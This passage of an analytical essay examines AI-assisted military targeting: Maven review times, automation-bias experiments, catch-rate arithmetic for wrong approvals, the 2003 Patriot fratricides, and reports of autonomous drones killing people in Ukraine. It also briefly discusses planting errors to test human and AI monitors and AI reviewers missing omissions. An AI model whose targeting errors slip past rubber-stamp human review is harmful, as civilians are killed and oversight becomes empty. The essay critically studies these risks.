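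The review time per target may also have been shorter. The count of 1,000 includes only targets that the military struck. If reviewers looked at three candidates for every one they approved, they had less than 10 minutes for each instead of 29. Keeping 20 reviewers on duty throughout also takes 40 people working 12-hour shifts, so a cell with 20 people in total would have only about 14 minutes for each target. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all have to look at every target, they share those minutes.

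An average review time doesn't show how short the quickest reviews are. An officer can put off reviewing an air base for hours, but a moving truck may be out of range in five minutes. Even if reviews averaged an hour, officers could be spending only 30 seconds on each truck.

### Whether the checking keeps up

CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on the interface, which lets people validate the software's labels, but it offers no measurement of how carefully they do so at 1,000 targets a day.

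US commanders make a similar claim. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote a March 2026 statement in which Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, wrote that people will always make the final decisions about what to shoot, while AI turns hours of work into seconds. Palantir also says that people select and approve the targets, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Both statements describe who has the authority to decide, which is the same whether an officer studies a strike for an hour or for five seconds before approving it.

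Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, offers a better argument for the claim. He says that before these tools existed, people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. If software does the gathering, an army can work much faster without spending any less time on analysis. The old way wasn't especially rigorous either. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Manson describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot.

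Cukor's percentages are rough, but they can be used to test the Scarlet Dragon result. Suppose each target took the 2003 cell 100 minutes of staff time, 97 for gathering and 3 for analysis. A cell with a hundredth of the staff and the same output has 1 minute of staff time for each target. Even if software did all the gathering, human analysis would fall from 3 minutes to 1. In this model, a staff can become about 33 times as productive without spending less time on analysis for each target. Beyond that, either the software has to do some of the analysis or less analysis gets done.

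Manson believes something like this is already happening. She told GZERO Media that commanders still make the final call, but the process behind their decisions now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. Her example is an army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first, came around to it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He had little insight into why the software had flagged them.

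Her evidence is several years of reporting and, for this point, one soldier's experience. We can't tell from it how many targeters do the same, or whether the targets he accepted were wrong. If the software was always right, he was right to click "accept" each time. But his account describes what a person did at the screen, which the statements from CSIS, Cooper and Palantir do not.

A case outside targeting shows that analysts can believe an AI system's wrong answer. The US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to think the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. The system had access to signals intelligence and public information. The article doesn't identify it as Maven, which also combines many feeds. A map that combines 179 sources is convenient, but it can make a guess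 from one source look as reliable as the rest.

I think the claim that faster targeting loses no rigor is plausible for a modest increase in speed but unproven for a hundredfold one. At that scale, whether rigor is lost depends on how accurate the software is.

### What a count of targets leaves out

Throughput includes mistaken strikes as well as correct ones, and mistakes can increase even as the error rate falls. If a staff goes from 100 targets a day to 1,000 and its error rate falls from 5% to 1%, it makes 10 mistakes a day instead of 5. Across 13,000 targets, each percentage point of error means 130 wrong strikes. Al-Monitor reported in April 2026 that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran.

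Public accounts of detection are mostly anecdotal. The first algorithms went to a US base in Somalia in December 2017 and worked badly. Manson explains to Hendrix that they judged each frame of video separately, so detections flickered on and off. The algorithms also marked nearly everything. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using them. Project Maven then sent someone to work alongside the analysts and adjust the software, and eventually an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Manson says the technology stayed "extremely shonky" for years afterward.

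According to Probasco, soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises also noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. The study, whose interviews ended in February 2024, gives no percentages and doesn't compare the algorithm with human analysts, so an officer can't use it to judge how far to trust a yellow box in snow. But the episode shows why a single test result is soon out of date. Developers change the models every few months, and the images change with the season and the country.

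An accurate detection can also lead to the wrong strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, describes a case from the October 2019 US raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men. Barakat, who survived but lost an arm, told NPR that they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

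The software had correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the case would count as a success in a test of detection accuracy and add one to a tally of targets struck.

Civilian casualty counts are closer to what matters, but they also have problems. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, finds no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm. According to its headline, civilian harm increased. But the number of US strikes that Maven's algorithms aided is still classified, and harm can also rise because a military attacks more often or loosens its rules. The investigation is a reason to doubt that Maven made strikes safer, but it doesn't establish that Maven caused the additional deaths.

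## What a person's approval adds, and when it becomes a formality

Suppose targeting software shows an officer a truck that has stopped at a depot three times this week, with a score of 0.87. The officer's approval protects people only if the officer had some chance of discovering that the software was wrong and could then have stopped the attack.

### What a reviewer can do that the software did not

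A reviewer is most useful when they consult evidence the software never had. Suppose the officer calls a liaison who knows the district and learns that the depot has been handing out flour since Tuesday. Rereading the score could not have revealed this, because nobody had entered it in the system. A reviewer who looks only at the software's output tends to repeat its mistakes, as Lavender's reviewers reportedly did when a phone had passed to someone else.

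Whether a person may lawfully be attacked can also depend on context. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), the legal researcher Rosa Villar points to civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. They lose their protection from attack only while they do so. A man who carried shells on Monday may be a protected civilian on Thursday, so somebody has to find out what he is doing now.

A reviewer can also refuse a strike that would be legal. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser advises on whether a strike would be lawful ("could we?") and a policy adviser on whether it should go ahead ("should we?"). Its hypothetical example is a commander responsible for many coalition deaths who is hiding near an important cultural site. The expected civilian harm is within the limits, but he is also in secret contact with a faction exploring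 a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks, considerations that a target score doesn't cover.

People can also overrule software that is right. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The power to overrule software helps only if the person is right often enough when the two disagree.

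### What a real review needs

Nadibaidze writes in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* that a human presence doesn't guarantee judgment and that operators need "time and space to deliberate". How much time they need depends on how hard the system's recommendation is to check. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) summarizes a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people skip a check when the effort outweighs the loss they expect from following bad advice. An officer who can open the drone footage with one click may well look at it. If getting the footage requires a request to another unit and a 20-minute wait, and there are 60 trucks in the queue, even a conscientious officer will probably go by the score.

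The reviewer also needs information from outside the system and enough competence to use it. For example, the reviewer needs to be able to tell an ammunition truck from a flour truck, and to know if the classifier performs poorly in snow.

The reviewer also has to be able to reject a target without being punished. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a written defense and an argument with a colonel, officers will refuse less often than they should. The Israeli officer who described superiors shouting for more targets was in a poor position to reject names.

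Plenty of one of these doesn't make up for a lack of another. An officer who has a whole afternoon to review a target but no information except the system's score can't check whether the score is right.

### Experiments on automation bias

To measure automation bias, researchers usually let people answer alone, show them wrong advice, and count how many give up a correct answer.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's from the shape of its wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was out of view and they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide. In most rounds, participants answered, received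 a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as well tested or still in testing.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. People who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always an error.

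Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. The advice was wrong in only about half of those trials. When it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

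These figures understate how often advice overturned a correct answer, because they include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no correct answer to change. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, barely better than chance. If their first answers in the real rounds were about as good, wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the civilians'.

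The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials, and conclude that cadets were no less averse to algorithms than civilians. About half the trials had correct advice, so people kept their original answer in roughly nine out of ten of those trials. The figure is hard to interpret because many of those answers were presumably already right.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more alarming result from a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight gray images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and it agreed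 or disagreed at random.

In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% on first answers to 53.8% in those cases. In a second experiment, run online with 423 people, the reversal rate was 67.3% and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Making the robot look and behave more like a person made only a small difference.

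Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedure. Participants could no longer see the symbol and were not told whether they had been right, and those who gave in had initially been only about 49% confident. The experiment is therefore more informative about officers who have only a vague impression and conflicting advice from a machine than about officers who can open the footage.

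### How far the results apply to trained officers

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, which is a reason to expect military personnel to do this kind of identification differently. Horowitz and Kahn had seen no such reason, and had argued that civilians were a reasonable stand-in because fairly low-ranking personnel would do the work.

Studies of other professions suggest the same. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for it was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer.

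Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to change a correct estimate to a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

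So the civilian figures probably exaggerate how often trained officers would follow bad advice about something they can see. The cadets' result is weaker evidence that officers would catch errors in a list of suspected militants. A cadet could compare the aircraft with a guide, but nobody can tell from a man's photograph that his rating of 80 should have been 30. The cadets were also volunteers completing ten rounds of a survey for a little course credit, and no commander was waiting for targets.

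They also saw advice that was wrong about half the time. Software in use for months may be right nearly every time, which seems to make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The aircraft experiments also measured only how people respond to advice, so they couldn't test errors of omission, in which nobody acts because the software raised no alert.

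An approval can become a formality without any automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a procedure requires staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is the organization's decision, not a weakness in the operator. In a footnote, they cite the Washington Post and call early reports that Lavender's reviewers had only seconds "likely incorrect". The same footnote attributes the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The officers who spoke to +972 did say that reviews took only seconds, but they too described orders from above, which teaching individual officers to be skeptical would not have changed.

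### What happens to responsibility when one option is left

Software can also shape a decision by removing choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people recruited online oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Some participants could choose from all six actions, while for others the software grayed out the ones it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. On the last flight, every action led to a crash so that everyone experienced a failure.

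Participants with one selectable action felt less morally responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had understood less and had done less to cause it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. Having a single option made people faster and more accurate, since the software always left the correct action available. Cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy.

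Target approval closely resembles the single-action condition, because the officer sees one nomination and can accept or reject it. In the experiment, however, rejecting everything did not help a drone in trouble, and participants did it in fewer than 2% of decisions, whereas an officer who rejects a nomination prevents a strike, at least for the moment. The experiment involved no weapon and no trained operators, so it can't show whether this difference keeps the officer's sense of responsibility intact.

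The result for two actions may be more troubling than the result for one, because if a second option is enough to make people feel responsible, a designer could add a useless one and get the same effect. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Someone can sincerely feel responsible for a decision that the interface had largely settled, and who is legally to blame for it is a separate question.

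### What the catch rate does

The catch rate is the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject. The number of wrong targets they approve is

wrong approvals = nominations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of the 100 wrong ones, so 20 are approved. The army then raises the number of targets to 5,000 but keeps the same reviewers, who now have a fifth of the time for each target, and their catch rate falls to 40%.

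| Situation (invented) | Nominations | Wrong | Catch rate | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original volume | 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Five times the volume, same care | 5,000 | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| Five times the volume, less care | 5,000 | 500 | 40% | 300 |
| Five times the volume, everything approved | 5,000 | 500 | 0% | 500 |

The number of nominations grows fivefold, while wrong approvals grow fifteenfold, from 20 to 300. Of the 280 extra wrong approvals, 80 come from the higher volume and 200 from poorer checking. To get back down to 20, the reviewers would have to catch 96% of wrong nominations, or the software's error rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.7%.

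Every row has a human in the loop. In the last row, a person approves each target, but their review does not change the result.

A catch rate of 40% is roughly what experts in other fields have achieved in tests. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and found that education experts caught 44% of them and also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors. These tasks are very different from targeting, and the public accounts of Maven and Lavender give no catch rate for comparison.

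### Does approval create an illusion, or does automation free people to judge?

Villar argues that human approval gives support systems a legitimacy they haven't earned. The law requires an assessment of each target in its circumstances. The software picks out features it has found relevant, correlates them and produces a target profile ready for attack. The reviewer sees the profile without the circumstances that gave the data its meaning, so authorizing it can't amount to that assessment. Yet because a person approved it, the public assumes that someone took due care. In her view, support systems therefore avoid the suspicion people have of autonomous weapons, although they can damage human judgment just as much.

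*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about AI in general. It says "human in the loop" has become a label that makes systems sound safe without describing what the person does. It also cites the researcher Ben Green, who argues that requiring human oversight can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

Supporters of the software, however, see it as an aid to human judgment. Frank Whitworth, as director of the US agency that helped run Maven, called it a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker", in a remark that Nadibaidze quotes. Drew Cukor's estimate of how long staffs once spent gathering data suggests how much time software could free for judgment. The War on the Rocks essay proposes that AI also improve the review itself, by finding precedents, flagging allies' concerns and attacking each recommendation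 as a "red team" would. It concedes that current review processes can't handle a thousand strikes a day, and that questioning the software's reasoning may use up the time the software saved.

Villar argues persuasively that approval can be empty when a reviewer gets only a name and a number. Her argument is weaker when the reviewer can open the video behind the label, as Maven's users can. She accepts tools that display information and leave people to work out which targets are lawful, but a support system can do this and also nominate targets. She does not show that nominations always make approval empty.

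The pathologists are evidence for the other side, since AI advice improved their work despite the errors it introduced. But Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Wilson and colleagues, surveyed more than 100 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Combining the two improved results where the person had been better than the AI and worsened them where the AI had been better. If software already recognizes trucks better than officers do, asking officers to recheck its labels may make the labels worse. They would do more good working on questions the software can't answer, such as what is in the depot.

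Much of the disagreement is about how an army uses the time that targeting software saves. It can examine each target for longer or process more targets, and officials have mostly advertised the software as a way to process more.

### Remedies, and the evidence for them

One remedy is to have a separate team investigate a random sample of approved targets using other evidence. In the invented example with 300 mistakes among 4,800 approvals, a sample of 300 would turn up about 19, enough to show that something was wrong. If the sample turned up none, the army could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, which still allows up to 48 wrong approvals among 4,800. The check can help the people in the sample only if the team finishes before the strikes. The reported check of Lavender's list also used a random sample, and the Israeli army responded by relying on the list more.

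Checking a sample of the items the software didn't flag can reveal what it missed. The closest evidence is *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food benefits. When human reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target by reviewing flagged cases alone. The number rose to 24 when other cases also received ordinary review. This supports sampling unflagged items, but the simulation didn't include the dangers of combat or a shortage of analysts.

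Planting errors is a way to measure how many the reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies put deliberate flaws into the work they monitor and count how many get past both the software and the people. An army could put false nominations in the queue, provided that a separate safeguard kept any the reviewer approved from reaching a weapon. The errors would have to be as subtle as real ones, because crude errors are easier to catch and would make reviewers look better than they are. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of the largest planted errors and 29% of the smallest. The experts also revised their own ratings almost as rarely when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%), even though they often noticed the problem. An army should therefore count how often reviewers refuse a nomination, because noticing a problem doesn't stop a strike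 unless someone acts on it.

The case for making reviewers record their reasons is weaker. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes research showing that explanations from an AI don't reduce overreliance on their own and can increase it. Researchers have been more hopeful about delaying the AI's advice or making people decide first. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing a period of deliberation before the advice, which reduced overtrust in a study of meal planning. But participants in their own experiments answered first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. None of this research tests written reasons, and officers could easily end up pasting the same stock phrase into every file.

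Records are more clearly useful after a strike. The War on the Rocks essay points to the review of a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators can't reconstruct this if the file contains only a score and a record that someone clicked to approve.

Limiting how many decisions a person reviews gives them more time for each one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied how many figures a reviewer could look up while checking a financial brief. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. However, the reviewer was an AI model, which doesn't get bored. A person might not use extra time to check more, and the pathologists were misled about as often without time pressure as with it.

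Caps also reduce the number of correct targets approved. In the invented example, going from 5,000 nominations back to 1,000 reduces wrong approvals from 300 to 20 and correct ones from 4,500 to 900 (if reviewers never reject a correct target). The army gives up about 13 correct targets for each mistake it avoids. Hiring five times as many reviewers would keep all 4,500 and, at the old catch rate, let 100 mistakes through. A commander who decides that the cap loses too many targets and that the reviewers are too hard to find is accepting 200 more wrong approvals than the larger staff would make.

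Using AI as the red team could avoid that choice if it worked. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* gives some reason for caution. It found that AI models checking clinical notes were bad at noticing what a note had left out, and five types of fix failed to make detection good enough to use. Physicians in the comparison study also missed many errors, but they caught omissions about as often as other kinds. In targeting, an AI reviewer might likewise fail to notice that an assessment left out the children on the truck bed.

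## When the weapon selects and attacks by itself

When an autonomous weapon mistakes a flour truck for an army truck, it attacks without waiting for an officer's approval. Once operators can no longer stop the weapon, they can't prevent any of its mistakes, so the catch rate in the formula for wrong approvals is zero. The number of wrong attacks then depends only on how often the software misidentifies things and how many opportunities it gets.

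People therefore have to check in advance, by predicting what the weapon will meet and how it will respond, perhaps an hour before it attacks and from many kilometers away. Blanchard and Bruun write that such predictions are always somewhat uncertain. Limits on the weapon make prediction easier.

### Limits set before launch

The army on the river can limit a munition's target type, search area, flight time and number of attacks. It can also keep a way to call the munition back.

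The type of target determines which other objects the software can mistake for it. Israel's Harpy drone, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* dates to the early 1990s, finds and attacks radar emitters. Few civilian objects transmit like an air defense radar, so there are few that a Harpy could mistake for its target. A munition designed to find trucks could mistake many farm vehicles for military ones. But even a correctly identified radar may stand next to a hospital, and limiting the type of target does not protect the patients there.

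The size of the area a weapon searches limits how many civilian objects it can mistake for targets. Suppose there are two civilian trucks in every square kilometer, and the software has a 5% chance of mistaking each one for an army truck. If it examines n civilian trucks and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 19% in 2 square kilometers, with 4 civilian trucks, and 64% in 10 square kilometers, with 20, although the error rate for each truck is the same.

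A time limit has a similar effect, because the longer the munition circles, the more trucks drive into the area. It also limits how old the soldiers' information can be when the munition strikes. At 21:00 they may know that there are no civilians on the road, but by 05:00 farmers could be driving to market.

Limiting the number of attacks caps the damage from mistakes but doesn't make them less likely. A munition with one warhead can hit only one wrong truck, but ten of them can hit ten, and if they run the same software, a condition that causes one to misidentify its target, such as fresh snow, may affect them all.

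Recalling the weapon lets people correct errors they discover after launch, such as when a liaison calls to say that a targeted depot is handing out flour. Recall requires a working radio link and someone with time to use it. An army that wants an autonomous weapon because the enemy jams its radios will often be unable to recall it for the same reason. The army could program the weapon to abort its attack whenever the link fails, but then the enemy could defeat it by jamming.

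*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) treats setting limits in advance as a form of command. Many Western armies practice "mission command", in which a leader states the purpose, sets the constraints and acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates with the rest. Hepworth and colleagues expect people to command robots in much the same way instead of controlling every step, though they grant that machines meet some of the principles only in certain contexts. The comparison is weakest when circumstances change. A good lieutenant who found people queuing for flour at the depot would realize that the commander would no longer want the attack, but the munition checks only whether the truck fits the profile and is inside the area.

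### Patriot: one system with two modes

The US Army's Patriot air defense system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its computer compares each track with criteria for different threats. The system also sends a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF).

The Patriot crew has to order each launch in manual mode but only supervises in auto-fire mode, so a switch turns Patriot from a decision support system into an autonomous weapon. Changing modes doesn't make the system classify targets more accurately.

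US Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq: nine ballistic missiles, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died in the two aircraft. Patriot had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The count of 11 omits every friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked and left alone, so the alarming proportion of two wrong targets in 11 is not the system's error rate.

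The Tornado is the better documented case. On March 22, 2003, it was descending rapidly from 23,000 feet toward Ali al-Salem air base in Kuwait, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Its IFF did not respond. FlightGlobal's 2004 report on the British inquiry describes a suspected power failure in the IFF, which had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally. The Patriot crew fired, and the missile hit the plane before either man could eject.

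### What the inquiries found

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The UK Ministry of Defence examined Patriot itself more closely, and its list of contributory factors includes the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules for engaging them, firing doctrine, crew training and IFF procedures. The two accounts are compatible, because procedures that a crew can follow and still kill two allies are themselves flawed.

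According to the press report, the criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available. A profile broad enough to fit many kinds of missile will also fit more friendly aircraft.

The British list also includes "autonomous Patriot battery operation". Here "autonomous" means that the battery was working apart from the wider air defense network, not that the missiles launched themselves. This separation, which FlightGlobal connects with the battery's communications equipment, would have left the crew with fewer ways to get evidence from outside their own system.

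The crew also had very little time to check whether the track was really an incoming missile. The Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery, or roughly one minute's flying time, when the missile hit it. Suppose that letting a real missile through would kill ten people at the battery (an invented number) and shooting down a friendly plane would kill two. By the formula for setting a threshold, firing causes less expected harm whenever the probability of a missile is above 2 / (2 + 10), or about 17%. The crew could therefore weigh the harms correctly and still fire at something that was probably a friendly aircraft. They needed a good estimate of the probability of a missile, and most fast objects near a coalition air base were presumably coalition aircraft.

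The evidence about the operators' training is less specific. In early 2004, Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defense branch, asked researchers to look into the shootings. He was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation" among crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. He had these concerns when he requested the study, so they aren't its findings. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the shootings to "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

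According to Central Command's account, the crew chose to fire on the Tornado, though people sometimes cite the case as an example of a machine deciding alone. In auto-fire mode, the same classification could have led to a launch without any action by the crew. Manual mode gave them a chance to stop the attack, but they had neither the time nor the information to use it well.

### Drones that lose their link

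A pilot who steers a small drone by video can lose control of it when the enemy jams the radio link. One solution is to equip the drone with machine vision so that it can finish the attack without the link. Russia and Ukraine have increasingly focused on developing such drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

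With the simpler kind of drone, the pilot marks a truck on the screen, the software tracks it, and the drone hits it even if the link fails. Just Security describes earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 in roughly this way. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A drone that flies to a road and looks for a truck by itself is selecting a new target, so it is autonomous.

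A drone following a marked truck can end up selecting a target itself during the same flight. The software may start tracking a similar truck by mistake. If it loses sight of the marked truck completely, the drone may end the pursuit or search for something similar, depending on its programming. If it searches, it becomes an autonomous weapon without anyone having switched it to that mode.

In a harder example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it isn't clear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could also identify and prioritize targets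 with onboard vision and correct their course after losing the signal.

The loss of a weapon's data connection to its operator doesn't prove that the weapon chose its own target. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without such a connection. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

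### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist published the first-hand report of the Ukrainian case on June 10, 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who said he had supplied the technology. He described the test at a press event organized by the Ukrainian embassy.

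TSN's *Как украинские дроны с ШИ впервые в истории сами решили убить оккупантов* gives the most detailed summary. In Kokhanovskyy's account, an unnamed military unit used ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. The drones flew 3 to 5 kilometers to the front in about ten minutes, then entered "Terminator mode", in which the software looked for targets in a set area and attacked them. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, quotes him: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The unit had no video and no way to intervene. Because the target type was more or less "everything", the soldiers were relying almost entirely on having chosen the right area.

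Afterward the unit sent piloted drones to look at the results. Kokhanovskyy said that the targets hit included several soldiers and one truck.

Little is confirmed beyond the fact that he said this. He wasn't present at the test, and nobody has video of the attack. The Ukrainian defense ministry did not answer questions about it, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Kyiv will probably never confirm it. On a busy front, artillery or another drone could have killed the soldiers. Images of the same ground from just before the test would help to rule that out, but none are public. It also isn't known how many of the ten drones hit something, or whether they hit anything they shouldn't have. Many outlets have repeated the story without independently confirming it.

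Kokhanovskyy also said that the government is discussing with drone companies whether to relax its ban on using AI in the final stage of an attack. Companies like his might profit from that change, though he also called the test a one-off that nobody adopted more widely, an unlikely admission if he were trying to sell the technology. The story is plausible, but one man's secondhand account is weak evidence for the first autonomous killing in war. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* adds a statement from Maj. Danylo Polozhukhno, whose regiment took no part in the test, that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop.

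### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Physical evidence supports the Russian case. On July 6, 2026, a Molniya drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The first-hand report is a New York Times investigation published on August 24, for which reporters examined wreckage and spoke to Ukrainian officials and drone experts.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, lists the reasons for thinking the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Drones of this type had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators found that they contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, according to Ukrainian officials, so experts could read its stored terrain images and the code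 that showed what kinds of targets the drone could recognize.

The missing antenna is weak evidence that the drone was built to select its own target, because a drone that selects nothing and flies to fixed coordinates by matching the ground to stored images doesn't need an antenna either. The chip alone isn't conclusive, since it could be used for navigation. The code that lists target types is much better evidence.

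Reporters saw and photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Readers have to rely on Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war, for the claims about what was inside that drone and about the radio silence.

Operators had sent the drone that killed the three people to a particular gas station, where its software was supposed to pick the exact target, such as a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it did not get to that step because it failed to get around a nearby building. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded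 near people sheltering below.

If so, the drone crashed on its way to a place that people had chosen and where they could expect to find civilians, and the software didn't mistake three people for a propane tank. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, calls the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting caused civilian deaths. That can be true even if the targeting software didn't cause the deaths. A pilot watching the video might have steered around the building, so the lack of a link to a pilot may have mattered more than target selection.

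Russia and Ukraine are still experimenting with such drones. Ukraine says Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May, and former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine has tested its own system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that, until now, the large-scale use of machine vision has been to lock onto a target after an operator has chosen it.

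### The military case for autonomy

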